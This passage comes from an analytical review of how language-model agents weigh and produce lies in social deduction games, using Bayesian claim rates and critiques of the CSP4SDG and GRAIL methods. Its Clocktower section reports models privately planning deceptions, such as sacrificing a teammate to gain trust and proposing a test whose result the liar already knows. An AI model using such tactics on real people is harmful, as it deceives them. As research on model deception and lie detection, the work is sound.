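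However, 佐藤 and colleagues acknowledge that the model might not follow the instruction. Their rules also give an accused player little help in answering the accusation. If at least two other players suspect the agent when it makes its fourth statement, the program instructs the model to plead innocence, whatever the agent's role. It does not instruct the model to compare the accusation with the agent's role or the public facts.

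Overriding the model in a few situations does not make the rest of its play consistent. Sato and colleagues found about one self-contradictory statement in every five games with their original design. They suggest that the agent's own statements got lost in the long conversation history and that the agent was too easily influenced by other players. They also expect hand-written rules to work only in small games, because more players and roles create too many situations to plan for.

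Counting possible worlds is easier to extend to larger games. The 13-player game in the 2025 contest has 1,441,440 possible role assignments for someone who knows only the rules, and a program can still check them all. But players can infer less from some public facts in that game. With three werewolves, the game may continue after the village votes one of them out, so C could no longer conclude that B was human.

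## Deciding how much weight a claim deserves

Counting possible worlds treats them all as equally likely, but players' habits make some more likely than others. If werewolves rarely claim to be the seer, a world in which the werewolf made the claim should get less weight than one in which the possessed made it.

In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, a villager named two explanations for an accusation, that it came from an honest seer or from a lying werewolf. To decide how much weight the accusation deserves, the villager also needs to ask how often each kind of player would make it.

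### Bayes' rule for a role claim

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine such answers. For a role claim it can be written like this:

odds after the claim = odds before it × (chance that a real seer makes the claim ÷ chance that another player makes it)

A role claim is evidence only to the extent that an honest holder of the role is more likely to make it than a liar. If both are equally likely to make it, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the claim doesn't change the probability that the speaker holds the role, however sincere it sounds.

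Suppose that C is a villager and A speaks first, claiming to be the seer. Suppose also, for illustration, that real seers always make this claim, possessed players make it 90% of the time, werewolves 30% and villagers never. Nobody has measured these rates, but the figure for seers follows the usual advice, reported by Sato and colleagues, that the seer should reveal itself. Before A speaks, the odds that A is the seer are 1 to 3. If A is not the seer, it is equally likely to be the possessed, the werewolf or the other villager, so it would make the claim 40% of the time on average. A seer is therefore 2.5 times as likely as a non-seer to make the claim (1 ÷ 0.4), which raises the odds to 2.5 to 3. C should put the probability that A is the seer at about 45%.

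If nobody else claims the role all day, A's claim becomes much more credible, but only because this example assumes that real seers always speak. If the seer instead stays silent 10% of the time, whatever the others do, A has only a 49% chance of being the seer. The possessed also stays silent 10% of the time, so a lone claim doesn't help tell them apart. In practice, 49% is too low, because a real seer who hears a false claim has a strong reason to object.

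C's own role can also help it judge a claim. In Qi and Inaba's example, a villager trusts the self-declared seer who cleared it over the one who accused it. This is a mistake only if both are lying and the real seer hasn't come forward. A real seer who checks a villager always reports "human", while a liar might invent either result. If liars choose their targets at random and invent the two results equally often, and the real seer claims the role 90% of the time, the villager's conclusion is right about 96% of the time. That makes it a good bet, although the villager's reasoning made it seem proven.

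### Two players claim to be the seer

In the game where A and B both claim to be the seer and D and E do not, C again assumes that the real seer has claimed the role and that villagers don't pose as the seer, so exactly one of the two claims is false. The earlier count of possible worlds gave A, B, D and E each a 25% chance of being the werewolf.

With the rates above, the probability that the possessed claims and the werewolf stays silent is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The probability that the werewolf claims and the possessed stays silent is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. One of the two must have happened, so the probability that the false claimant is the possessed is 0.63 ÷ 0.66, or about 95%. The werewolf is then almost certainly one of the silent players, each with a probability of about 48%.

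This result depends heavily on the rates:

| The possessed claims | The werewolf claims | The false claimant is the possessed | Each silent player is the werewolf | Each claimant is the werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 95% | 48% | 2% |
| 90% | 60% | 86% | 43% | 7% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 30% | 90% | 5% | 2% | 48% |

When the two liars claim equally often, the claims no longer help C tell them apart, and each of the four players is back at 25%. When the werewolf claims more often than the other liar, C should vote for a claimant. C's best vote on the same transcript can therefore reverse depending on how C believes the other players behave.

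The reported results matter too. In the earlier game, A said that B was a werewolf and B said that D was human, which left five worlds. B was the seer in three of them, and E was the werewolf in one. The world where E was the werewolf is the only one in which the possessed made the false claim, so its weight is 0.63, while the other four have 0.03 each. These weights again assume that liars pick targets and results at random, and that the seer picks its target at random. E is therefore the werewolf with a probability of 84%, and B is the real seer with a probability of 92%. A's accusation is hard to believe because it would mean that a werewolf claimed to be the seer.

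If B had spoken only after A accused it, C would need to assume a higher rate of false claims by werewolves, because a werewolf that the real seer has caught has little to lose. At a rate of 90%, B's chance of being the werewolf rises from 8% to 21%. E is still the best vote, with a 72% chance of being the werewolf. In the earlier game, the village voted out B.

Using rates also lets a player give an assumption partial weight, whereas a plain count has to accept or reject it. With three claimants, the count either cleared the silent E or made E the most likely werewolf, depending on whether villagers might pose as the seer. Both results are too extreme if villagers occasionally do. If they do so 10% of the time, E has a 20% chance of being the werewolf and each claimant has about a 27% chance.

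### Opponents can change their habits

No fixed set of weights stays correct against a werewolf that knows it, and the werewolf can read the same table as the villagers. If villagers usually vote for silent players, a werewolf gains by claiming to be the seer, and if they switch to voting for claimants, it gains by staying silent.

Changing its habits has a drawback for the werewolf, though. If it and the possessed both claim 90% of the time, 81% of games have three claimants, which narrows the village's search. Only 18% have two claimants, the situation in which the werewolf hoped to hide.

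C may also be unsure how often the werewolf claims. Suppose C thinks 30% and 90% are equally likely rates. The average is 60%, so the second row of the table applies, and each silent player has a 43% chance of being the werewolf. C can vote sensibly here without knowing the exact rates, as long as it has good reason to think that the possessed is more likely to claim than the werewolf.

An agent can't learn from the rules how often players claim roles falsely, so it needs another source. *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* (2023), which describes a five-player agent called Deep Wolf, mentions only that the werewolf or the possessed may pose as the seer "in some cases". Hirata, Inaba and colleagues used logs of games between people to estimate how likely players are to take each action in a given situation, then built agents that act with those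 probabilities. In simulations, the villagers' side won 42% of games and the werewolves' side 56%, which was closer to real games than random play was. An agent could use the same kind of estimates to interpret other players' claims.

However, figures from human games may not apply to language models, and figures from one contest may not apply to the next. Watanabe and Kano's agent always claims to be the seer when it is the possessed, while Okada and Ito's agent sometimes makes the same claim when it is a villager, so an average over such teams does not describe any of them well.

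### How *CSP4SDG* scores a statement

*CSP4SDG*, the method with hard and soft constraints, does not estimate how often each role lies. It sorts information into four types and gives each type a fixed treatment:

- Evidence fixes a player's role. In its Mafia games, for example, anyone killed at night must be an innocent bystander.
- Phenomena narrow the possibilities. If two players on an Avalon mission sabotaged it, the mission team must have included at least two evil players.
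- Assertions are flat statements by players, such as "I am Percival" (a good role in Avalon) or "X is evil".
- Hypotheses are weaker signs, such as a vague suspicion, a vote or a choice of teammates.

The solver discards every world that contradicts the evidence or the phenomena. It then scores each remaining world with this formula:

*S* = *wⁿ* × (1 + *h*)

*n* is the number of assertions that are true in that world, *w* is the weight of one assertion, and *h* is the sum of the weights of the hypotheses that are true there. Assertions multiply the score, while hypotheses only add to it. A world's probability is its score divided by the total for all worlds.

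The researchers can set each hypothesis's weight by hand, between 0.1 and 0.5, or base it on information gain, which is how much the hypothesis would reduce uncertainty about roles if it were true. Information gain doesn't measure how likely the hypothesis is to be true, so a bold lie may get more weight than a true statement that reveals less.

Under Bayes' rule, giving an assertion a weight *w* of 10 means treating players as ten times more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. The experiments used a weight of 10,000, but the rates used above for a lone seer claim justify a weight of 2.5.

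*CSP4SDG* uses a theorem to justify high weights. It states that if every assertion is truthful, the probability of any world differs by at most 1/*w* from its probability under hard constraints. The proof doesn't account for how many worlds break an assertion. Suppose that C has three worlds left after the village voted out B, and someone truthfully says that E is a werewolf, which is true in one of them. With *w* = 10, that world scores 10 and the other two score 1 each, so its probability is 10 ÷ 12, or 83%. A hard constraint would make it 100%, so the gap is 17 percentage points, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 10.

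With a weight of 10,000, the gap in this example shrinks to 0.02 points, so the slip matters little in practice. A much bigger problem is the condition that all assertions are truthful, which almost never holds in Werewolf.

### Three liars against two honest players

Suppose two honest players make assertions that fit the true world, and three liars make assertions that fit a false one. With *w* = 10, the true world scores 10² = 100 and the false one scores 10³ = 1,000, a ratio of ten to one in favour of the false world. With *w* = 10,000, the ratio rises to ten thousand to one.

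Three werewolves in a 13-player game could agree on such a story through their private channel. The five-player game has only two players on the werewolf's side, but the possessed can get the same effect if two villagers repeat its accusation. The program behind *CSP4SDG* removes duplicate constraints, but it stores each accusation with its speaker, so copies from different players would probably all count.

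If the three lies counted as one statement, the true world would lead by 100 to 10. An agent seldom knows in advance who is colluding, but it can give a statement a different weight in each world. In a world where the three speakers are werewolves, their agreement is unsurprising and should count very little against that world.

The formula gives an assertion the same weight in worlds where the speaker is evil as in worlds where the speaker is good. The researchers describe no separate rule for evil players' statements.

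The game with A and B shows what can go wrong. A says that it is the seer and that B is a werewolf, and B says that it is the seer and that D is human. If A is telling the truth, three of the four assertions are true, because B's statement about D is also true. If B is telling the truth, only B's own two assertions are true. With *w* = 10, and all 24 of C's worlds still possible, the formula gives a 77% probability that B is the werewolf. With *w* = 10,000, the probability is over 99.9%. The claim rates used earlier gave 8%.

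The difference comes from B's statement about D. A werewolf's invented "human" results are always correct, so C can't judge B's honesty from the fact that this one is true, yet the formula counts it as support for A. *CSP4SDG* was not tested on this game, but the same arithmetic would apply to any game in which liars can make true statements without putting themselves at a disadvantage.

### What *CSP4SDG* found in games between people

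The researchers tested the method on three sets of logs of games between people: 21 six-player games of Avalon, 44 games of Mafia with four to ten players, and 12,699 games of Avalon without any chat. GPT-4.1-mini turned the chat into constraints. For comparison, they asked a language model to estimate the roles itself, using the public record of missions or deaths and either the whole chat so far or only the current turn.

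The table shows two measures of accuracy for someone who has no private information. Marginal accuracy is the average probability that a method gives to a player's true role. Best-assignment accuracy is the share of players whose roles are right in the most probable world.

| Method | Mafia, marginal | Mafia, best assignment | Avalon, marginal | Avalon, best assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraints only | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
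| With assertions | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| With hypotheses weighted by information gain | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Language model, whole chat | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Language model, current turn only | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Language model with the solver's answer, including hypotheses | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

Random guessing scores 0.68 on Mafia and 0.27 on Avalon. The solver beat it by only a few points in each game, so the method does not reliably detect lies. The solver beat the language model by a much larger margin.

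The Mafia results are also limited evidence about role claims. These games had only two roles, and the researchers instructed GPT-4.1-mini to extract no assertions from them, so the first two rows are identical. Avalon is the better test. There, assertions raised marginal accuracy from 0.28 to 0.33, even though evil players' assertions counted as much as anyone's. This may have worked because good players outnumbered evil ones four to two. In five-player Werewolf, however, the werewolf and the possessed can both claim to be the seer, so false claims can outnumber the real seer's.

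*CSP4SDG* states that additional soft cues never lower the score, but on Mafia it fell from 0.90 to 0.76 with suspicions and votes added. This fall may show little about whether those cues misled the solver, because the 0.90 may have come from a lucky tie-break. With hard constraints alone, all the remaining worlds are tied, so the program has to pick one. A random pick would on average match the marginal accuracy of 0.70, but the order in which the program lists the worlds may have happened to favour the right answer.

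On Mafia, the language model did worse with the whole chat than with one turn, and it did worse than guessing in both cases. This would fit the idea that a longer conversation contains more misleading talk, but on Avalon the model did slightly better with the whole chat. Both Avalon scores are lower than the model would have got by giving each of the five roles a probability of 0.20.

Deception can't be the only cause of these errors, because the model also failed to use information it had. The researchers gave it the point of view of a mafia player, who knows the other mafia members and can therefore name every role. The model reading the whole chat still gave the true roles an average probability of only 0.59. This rose to 0.89 when the prompt also contained the solver's completely correct answer.

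### Stronger models, larger games and honest players who lie

The researchers repeated the Avalon test with five models. Marginal accuracy from the whole chat was 0.14 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.15 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and 0.16 for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All five reached 0.19 with the solver's answer. The solver helped more when the models also had private information. From the point of view of the Assassin, an evil player who knows the other evil player, they scored 0.11 to 0.20 alone and 0.41 to 0.46 with the solver.

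The evidence in *CSP4SDG* is too narrow to support its conclusion that larger models will not fix the problem and that structured reasoning will probably remain essential. All five models it tested date from early 2025 or before, and none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. In the 2026 tests by Shao and colleagues, two newer models gave dependent reports almost exactly the right weight when the prompt stated the dependence.

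The games without chat test whether votes and choices of teammates are useful on their own. In the paper's main results, treating these actions as hypotheses raised marginal accuracy from 0.29 to 0.33 in six-player games and from 0.30 to 0.36 in nine-player games. In the other game sizes, reported in an appendix, accuracy barely changed with seven players and fell by one or two points with five, eight and ten. A vote is thus a less dependable clue than the main results suggest.

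Players on the good side sometimes lie about their roles too, as when a villager claims to be the seer. The researchers excluded games where this happened, but found only four, two of Avalon and two of Mafia. In Avalon, the liar was usually Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil and who claimed to be Percival to stay hidden. In Mafia, bystanders claimed to be mafia members for fun.

In the two Avalon games, the solver's best assignment with assertions got no roles right, compared with 29% in the other games. Hard constraints alone got 5% right, and adding hypotheses raised this to 14%. The language model reading the whole chat got 9%. In the two Mafia games, hard constraints got 83% right, and adding hypotheses lowered this to 72%. Two games are far too few to measure how much false assertions reduce accuracy, but weighting them heavily would produce the kind of failure seen in Avalon.

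The remaining games are labelled truthful because no *good* player lied about a role. Evil players still lied in them, so the theorem about truthful assertions doesn't cover these games either.

### Asking the model to rate each role

The language model can also judge how much weight to give players' statements. Nakamori, Huang and Cheng (2025), in *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents*, tested this in games with two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four villagers. Each agent first writes down its reasons and then rates every other player from 0 to 4 for each of the four roles. A rating of 0 means the player definitely does not have the role, 2 means an even chance, and 4 means the player definitely has it.

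The agent uses these ratings to choose between two styles of play. In the "support" style it agrees with and defends likely allies, and in the "attack" style it challenges likely opponents. It reconsiders this choice after the night actions, after the debate and after the vote.

To measure accuracy, the researchers divided the rating an agent gave to a player's true role by the sum of its ratings for that player across all four roles. An agent that rates all four roles equally scores 0.25. GPT-4o-mini agents scored only about 0.30 when rating werewolves. If that average includes ratings by each werewolf's partner, who knows the werewolf's role, the villagers' average was below 0.30.

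The ratings seem to have hurt the villagers:

| What the agents on one side used | Villagers' win rate | Werewolves' win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 60% | 40% |
| Ratings only | 45% | 57% |
| Choice of style only | 80% | 52% |
| Both | 73% | 60% |

Nakamori and colleagues suggest that the villagers suffered from inaccurate ratings. Werewolves need ratings less for finding their enemies, since they already know each other, and can use them to look for the seer. Each setting had 30 matches, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. (No whole number of wins in 30 matches gives 45% or 52%, so there may also be an error in the table or the number of matches.)

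The rating scale allows contradictory answers. An agent could give a player a 2 for all four roles, which would mean a 50% chance of each, although the player has only one role. It could also rate two players as certain to be the seer, because nothing in the rating prompt requires the ratings for different players to be consistent. A program that checks possible worlds would reject both answers, but here the ratings go straight back into the model's prompt.

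### Limiting how much talk can change

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) describes GRAIL, an agent that uses a language model to judge what players say but strictly limits the effect of that judgement. GRAIL plays on the good side in six-player Avalon with four good players, two evil ones and no special roles, so the only role claim that matters is "I'm good".

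A small neural network uses the mission teams, votes and results to estimate how likely each player is to be evil. It learned from over 100,000 online games without their chat, though a later test found that 2,500 to 5,000 games would have been enough. A factor graph, which links unknown roles to the evidence and rules about them, combines these estimates with the requirement that exactly two players are evil.

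The language model reads the chat and decides whether suspicion of each player should be higher, lower or unchanged. The researchers don't ask it for a probability, because language models often handle numbers poorly. A program turns "higher" into a starting probability of 0.5 + β that the player is evil, and "lower" into 0.5 − β. The graph then combines this probability with the other evidence. The agent approves a mission team only if every member seems more likely good than evil.

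The GRAIL researchers tested values of β from 0.05 to 0.25. At 0.25, the whole conversation can raise a player's starting probability of being evil from 50% to 75%, which triples the odds. Three colluding liars can still get GRAIL's language model to answer "higher", but they can't push the starting probability past the limit set by β. In *CSP4SDG*, by contrast, a single assertion multiplies a world's score by 10,000.

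Giving the chat more weight helped only if the model understood it well. The researchers recalculated GRAIL's beliefs in finished games with different values of β. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell from 0.89 at β = 0.05 to 0.76 at β = 0.25. With the 405-billion-parameter version, it stayed between 0.88 and 0.90. The smaller model's judgements of the chat were also much less accurate on their own. An agent whose model is easy to fool should therefore give less weight to that model's opinion of the chat.

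GRAIL won 75% of its 80 games against evil teams of other agents. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, won 71%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two other agents won about 40% each. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the version of GRAIL that ignored chat when forming its beliefs still won 75% of 40 games. The version that used only the language model's judgements got much worse as the model got smaller.

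Three GRAIL agents and a human teammate played 15 games against two human opponents and won 10 (67%). Teams with OpenAI's o4-mini in place of GRAIL won 4 (27%). The difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). GRAIL was less certain of players' roles in these games than it had been against other agents, and the chat affected its beliefs more. Rahimirad and colleagues conclude that people lie better than the agents did, but also that what people say contains useful clues.

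GRAIL's method of combining evidence would need care in Werewolf, because it judges a player by the single most probable role assignment in which that player is evil, instead of adding up the probabilities of all such assignments. In the game with A and B, five equally likely assignments remained after the reports. A was the werewolf in two of them and E in one. Adding up the probabilities makes A twice as likely as E to be the werewolf, but GRAIL's method would rate the two equally.

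The neural network also learned from how people played on two Avalon websites. It does not use hand-set claim rates, but its estimates can be wrong in the same way if opponents play differently from those people or learn which cues it relies on.

The five-player game would also give such a network much less evidence. An Avalon game produces at least three missions, each with a team, a public vote and a result. By their last decision in five-player Werewolf, the honest players have seen only one vote and one death, and they know that the game is still going. The werewolf chooses who dies, so it can make even the death fit a false claim. A strict limit on talk would protect the honest players from a false seer but leave them close to guessing.

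## Lies made to fit the public facts

Public facts expose a lie only when they contradict it. An agent that counts possible worlds rules out a claim only if it is false in all of them, so a careful liar chooses a claim that is true in at least one. The liar has the same transcript as everyone else and often knows more about the roles. For instance, when a werewolf poses as the seer and reports a "human" result, the result is always right.

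The clearest examples of language models planning such lies come from Blood on the Clocktower, where players can also talk in private.

### Patel's Clocktower benchmark

For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had language models play 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower. In each game, all the good players were copies of one model and all the evil players were copies of another. One evil player is the Demon, who secretly kills a player each night, and the others are its minions. Only the evil players know from the start who is on which team. Each day the players vote on whom to execute, and the good team wins by executing the Demon.

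GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first, about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Elo is a rating system from chess in which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins:

expected win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

A gap of 430 points gives 92%, the figure Patel reports. The gap does not show how much of the improvement is in lying and how much in catching liars.

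One author built this benchmark with about $20,000 of API credits, and ratings from a few hundred games are imprecise. Clocktower Radio, a website with a separate eight-player benchmark of the same game, gave its top model a margin of error of 105 points after 34 matches. Patel describes the games that struck him most, so his examples show what the models can do but not how often they do it. Teams of identical copies may cooperate more easily than agents from different developers, which showed little teamwork in the 13-player AIWolf games. The ranking may already be out of date, since Zvi noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI and Anthropic had newer models out later that month, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

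### Claims that nobody can safely test

Some role claims are hard to disprove because testing them is too dangerous. The obvious way to test a claim to be the Saint, a good role, is to execute the claimant, but if the claim is true, the evil team wins immediately. According to Patel, good players usually resist executing anyone who makes this claim, so it can protect an evil player too.

Ignoring the claim is also risky. In 1,560 games on Clocktower Radio, players executed the Saint 71 times. If each of those executions ended the game, they account for 11% of the evil team's 629 wins.

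Other claims can be tested, but failing the test doesn't expose a liar. The Slayer, another good role, can publicly shoot one player during the game, and the target dies if it is the Demon. Nothing happens if a real Slayer shoots anyone else or if an impostor shoots, so a miss is compatible with both an honest Slayer and a liar. A hit is strong evidence for the claim because an impostor can't produce one. Clocktower Radio counted 99 hits and 241 fake shots, though the fake shots include both evil impostors and good players who were bluffing.

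### A true accusation of a teammate

In one of Patel's games, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team and Claude Opus 5.5 the good team. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that gets information about who the evil players might be. One of its minions, the Baron, had a power that would still work if the Baron died. In a private message, the Baron called itself "expendable" and suggested that the Demon accuse it. It also predicted that an Undertaker, a good player who learns the role of each executed player, might then back the Demon up.

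The Demon made the accusation, and the good players executed the minion. A real Undertaker then announced that the dead player had been the Baron and concluded that the Demon's information was genuine. The Demon became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

The public execution and the Undertaker's honest report together proved that the accusation was true. The good players also inferred that the accuser had learned this as the Investigator, but the accuser was the Demon, who had known its own minion from the start.

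The more willing evil players are to sacrifice each other, the less a confirmed accusation shows that the accuser is honest. Suppose the accuser is equally likely to be an honest Investigator or an impostor, and a real Investigator always names an evil player. If impostors name a teammate one time in five, and an innocent player otherwise, a confirmed accusation raises the chance that the accuser is honest from 50% to 83%. If they name a teammate half the time, the chance rises to only 67%, and if they always do, it stays at 50%.

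The sacrifice did little harm to the team in this game, because the Baron's power did not depend on its survival and dead players can still take part in conversations, as Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* explains. The trick is impossible in five-player Werewolf, where the only werewolf has no teammate to accuse. With three werewolves, as in the 13-player contest game, one could pose as the seer and truthfully report another, but the team would lose a third of its members.

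Human players also turn on their teammates, and the timing can expose them. In *The Traitors*, a television game, hidden Traitors "murder" a player at night and the whole group votes to banish players. Metro Weekly's *The Traitors* recap (2026) describes a Traitor named Joe who defended a fellow Traitor, then turned against her when she seemed likely to be banished. Another contestant noticed the change. A late accusation deserves less credit than an early one because a player gives up little by accusing a teammate who is about to leave anyway. Timing would not have helped against GPT-6 Astra, whose Demon made the accusation that led to the execution.

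### A test whose result the liars already know

In another of Patel's games, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team and Claude Opus 4.6 the good team. The good players, urged on by the Saint, had correctly identified the Demon and were about to execute it. But one of the minions could become the new Demon if the old one died. In its private reasoning, the minion noted that the good players would have no way to know.

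The minion joined the calls for the Demon's execution and, as a test, proposed that the players execute the Saint next if the game continued. The Saint, certain that the accused player was the Demon, called this a "fair deal". The Demon used its last words to urge the others to keep to the agreement.

The test relied on a public fact, whether the game continued, but the minion knew in advance whether it would. A continued game would prove only that a Demon was still alive. Under the agreement, it would also count as proof that the executed player had not been the Demon and that the Saint had lied. But the executed player could have been the Demon, because a minion can inherit the role. Even if the executed player was not the Demon, an honest Saint could have accused the wrong player.

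The minion who can inherit the Demon's role is called the Scarlet Woman, and Clocktower Radio counted such inheritances in 137 of its 1,560 games. Good teams won 931 games, 15 of them through a special rule for a role called the Mayor. If the Demon's death decided the other 916, the game continued after 137 of 1,053 Demon deaths, or about one in eight. At that rate, players who were 80% sure they had executed the Demon should still see about a one in three chance that they were right if the game continues. The exact figure depends on whether the Scarlet Woman is in the game, but the good players could have considered the possibility of inheritance from the rules alone.

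The five-player game allows a similar offer. Suppose A says, "I am the seer, and B is a werewolf. Vote B out, and if the game continues, vote me out tomorrow." A werewolf who said this would be risking the game, so the offer sounds honest, but the possessed loses nothing by making it. Unless B happens to be the werewolf, the game continues after B is voted out, which exposes A's lie too late to help. A village that keeps the agreement then votes out A, a second human, and loses.

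### Choosing the night's victim

The werewolf also creates public facts by choosing who dies. While posing as the seer, it can kill a player it has cleared. It can also leave the real seer alive and let the others wonder why that player was spared.

Suppose A and B both claimed to be the seer on Day 1, the village voted B out, and the game continued. The werewolf killed D overnight, and C, a villager, must now vote out A or E. C again assumes that the real seer claimed the role and no villager did, and ignores the results A and B reported. Four possible worlds remain. In two, A and E are the werewolf and the possessed, in either order, and can outvote C. C's vote matters in the other two, where either A is the seer and E is the werewolf, or A is the werewolf and E is a villager.

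E now argues that A can't be the seer, because the werewolf would have killed a real seer. D's death proves only that D was human. Whether it also counts against A depends on how the werewolf chooses its victims. The table compares the two worlds in which C's vote matters, starting with a 50% chance of each.

| What C believes about the werewolf | Chance that D dies if A is the seer | Chance that D dies if A is the werewolf | Resulting chance that A is the seer |
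|---|---|---|---|
| It kills a living seer 80% of the time and otherwise picks at random from the rest | 10% | 33% | 23% |
| It always picks at random | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| It always spares a living seer, and otherwise picks at random | 50% | 33% | 60% |

A werewolf that expects C to hold the first belief has a reason to spare the seer, even though the seer then gets another check. If C expects the werewolf to do this, the same death becomes evidence in A's favour.

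C should also avoid giving this argument too much weight. With the claim rates used earlier, in which the possessed poses as the seer 90% of the time and the werewolf does so 30% of the time, the odds that A is the seer are 21 to 1 before the night. Even under the first belief in the table, they fall only to about 6 to 1.

When someone is murdered in *The Traitors*, players can draw opposite conclusions about the person the victim suspected. After the Traitors murdered a contestant who had been accusing Wyatt, another player, Kriste, blamed Wyatt. Metro Weekly's recap objected that Wyatt had no logical reason to target his own accuser. In its recap of the next episode, Kriste called the murder a "double bluff". Katie, who really was a Traitor, then tried the same bluff. She and a new partner murdered Ben, who suspected her and had publicly begged to be spared. She thought nobody would believe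 that a Traitor would do it. Metro Weekly doubted that this was wise, since nothing would have linked her to the other two candidates for murder.

There is less evidence that language models choose night victims to mislead. Clocktower Radio counted 42 "star passes", in which the Imp (the Demon in these games) kills itself at night and a minion takes its place. To the other players, this looks like an ordinary murder. If they infer that the victim was good, they may go on believing what it told them.

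### When role swaps make honest reports false

In One Night Ultimate Werewolf, an honest report of a player's card can be wrong by morning because cards can be swapped during the night. The game has one night, one discussion and one vote. *Learning to Discuss Strategically* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a five-player version with eight role cards: two Werewolves, two Villagers, a Seer, a Robber, a Troublemaker and an Insomniac. Each player receives one card, and the other three stay in a pool. The Robber may swap cards with another player and look at the new card. The Troublemaker may then swap two other players' cards without looking, and the Insomniac checks its own card at the end of the night. Players win or lose according to the card they hold in the morning, even if they don't know what it is.

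In an example from Jin and colleagues, Player 3 is the Seer and sees that Player 4 is the Robber. Player 4 then swaps cards with Player 1, the Troublemaker. Player 1 still acts in its original role and swaps the cards of Players 3 and 5. If Player 3 says in the morning, "I am the Seer, and Player 4 is the Robber", both parts are false, because Player 3 is now a Villager and Player 4 is now the Troublemaker.

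An agent that treated this statement as a claim about the present would wrongly conclude that Player 3 was lying. It should record what Player 3 saw and when, then work out which swaps could have followed. But a Werewolf whom the Seer has caught can also use the possibility of swaps to lie, by claiming that someone took its card after the Seer looked.

A false claim is also less likely to face a competing claim. In the five-player AIWolf game, one player is always the seer. Here, the Seer card may be in the pool, and a Werewolf who knows only its own card should put the chance of that at three in seven, or 43%. Some versions also include the Drunk, who must swap its card with one from the pool without looking, according to the role list in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025). An honest Drunk doesn't know its own final role, so a liar who claims to be the Drunk has very little to explain.

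Jin and colleagues also analysed a three-player game with two Werewolves and a Robber, in which only the Robber knows whether it has swapped cards. They looked for equilibria, in which no player would do better by changing strategy alone. If α is the probability that the original Werewolves give to "the Robber did not swap", the Robber's expected payoff, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), is

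1 + 1 ÷ (2α) − 1 ÷ (4α²)

for values of α between 1/4 and 1/2. At α = 1/2, the two Werewolves vote for each other and the Robber always wins. At α = 1/4, both vote for the Robber and it always loses. What the Robber really did doesn't appear in the formula. Its result depends entirely on how far the others believe a statement that they can't check.

Swaps can also change a player's motives. In 120 games that GPT-4 played against itself, it chose a deceptive tactic 23% of the time when it started as the Robber, compared with 2% as the Seer and 75% as a Werewolf. Jin and colleagues suggest that some Robbers lied because they had taken a Werewolf card. A player who truthfully claims to have started as the Robber may therefore now be working for the Werewolves.

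The effect on win rates is less certain. Jin and colleagues' best agent used a policy trained on game logs to choose between honest and deceptive tactics. Playing for the village, it won an average of 46% of games against four kinds of opponent, and 38% when the Robber had swapped the Werewolf's card. With 30 games against each opponent, this difference could be due to chance. The agents also used an early version of Gemini.

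Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, ran 500 games of One Night with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that different agents won 54% to 62% of games on the village side and 40% to 51% on the Werewolf side. But the agents' overall win rates fit these figures only if they played for the Werewolves about four times in five. The headings for the two sides are probably swapped, which would mean that the Werewolves had the advantage.

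### Asking how a liar would have produced the confirmation

When something confirms a player's claim, an honest agent can ask whether a liar could have arranged the same confirmation just as easily. If so, the agent should trust the player no more than before. Any evil player could have named the Baron, so the Undertaker's report did little to distinguish an honest Investigator from the Demon. But only a real Slayer can kill the Demon with a shot, so a kill does distinguish the Slayer from an impostor.

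An honest player can test someone who claims a role by asking about a role that a good player has kept secret. Evil players in Clocktower know each other, but the rules don't generally tell them which good player has which role, so a correct report about a good player's secret role is better evidence than a correct report about an evil player.

Before agreeing to a proposed test, the agent can list the ways each outcome could arise. For the deal with the Saint, it would have to ask how the game could continue if the executed player *was* the Demon, and the list of roles contains an answer. The question is harder after the execution, because by then the players have committed to an interpretation and the liars can remind them of it.

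A program that counts possible worlds can help here. When the accusation against the Baron is confirmed, the program keeps both the worlds where the accuser is the Investigator and those where the accuser is the Demon, because the accusation is true in both. A summary should also keep both possibilities open, by recording that a player who claimed to be the Investigator was right about the Baron.

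The agent can accept the confirmed accusation and still be cautious about the accuser. Real Investigators also make correct accusations, and a village that ignored all of them would lose its best information. The good players in Patel's game were right to execute the Baron, but they could still have treated the accuser as a possible Demon.

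## How well models lie and detect lies in measured games

Patel describes single games, but several groups have tried to measure how often models' lies succeed over hundreds or thousands of games. Their results are hard to compare because some researchers label statements by the speaker's role, some ask the speaker what it intended, and some only count who wins.

### Role, falsehood and intent

In the five-player game, a werewolf who poses as the seer and says "B is human" has told the truth about B, but wants to mislead the others about its own role. A villager who misreads the discussion and says "A must be the werewolf" may be wrong without meaning to mislead anyone. The possessed may accuse the real werewolf by accident, and a villager who falsely claims to be the seer is lying to help the village.

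A speaker's role, the truth of a statement and the intent to mislead can occur in almost any combination. A game log shows every player's role and lets researchers check claims about roles and results, but not remarks such as "B seems nervous". The log doesn't record intent, so researchers have to infer it or ask the model.

### Asking speakers whether they lied

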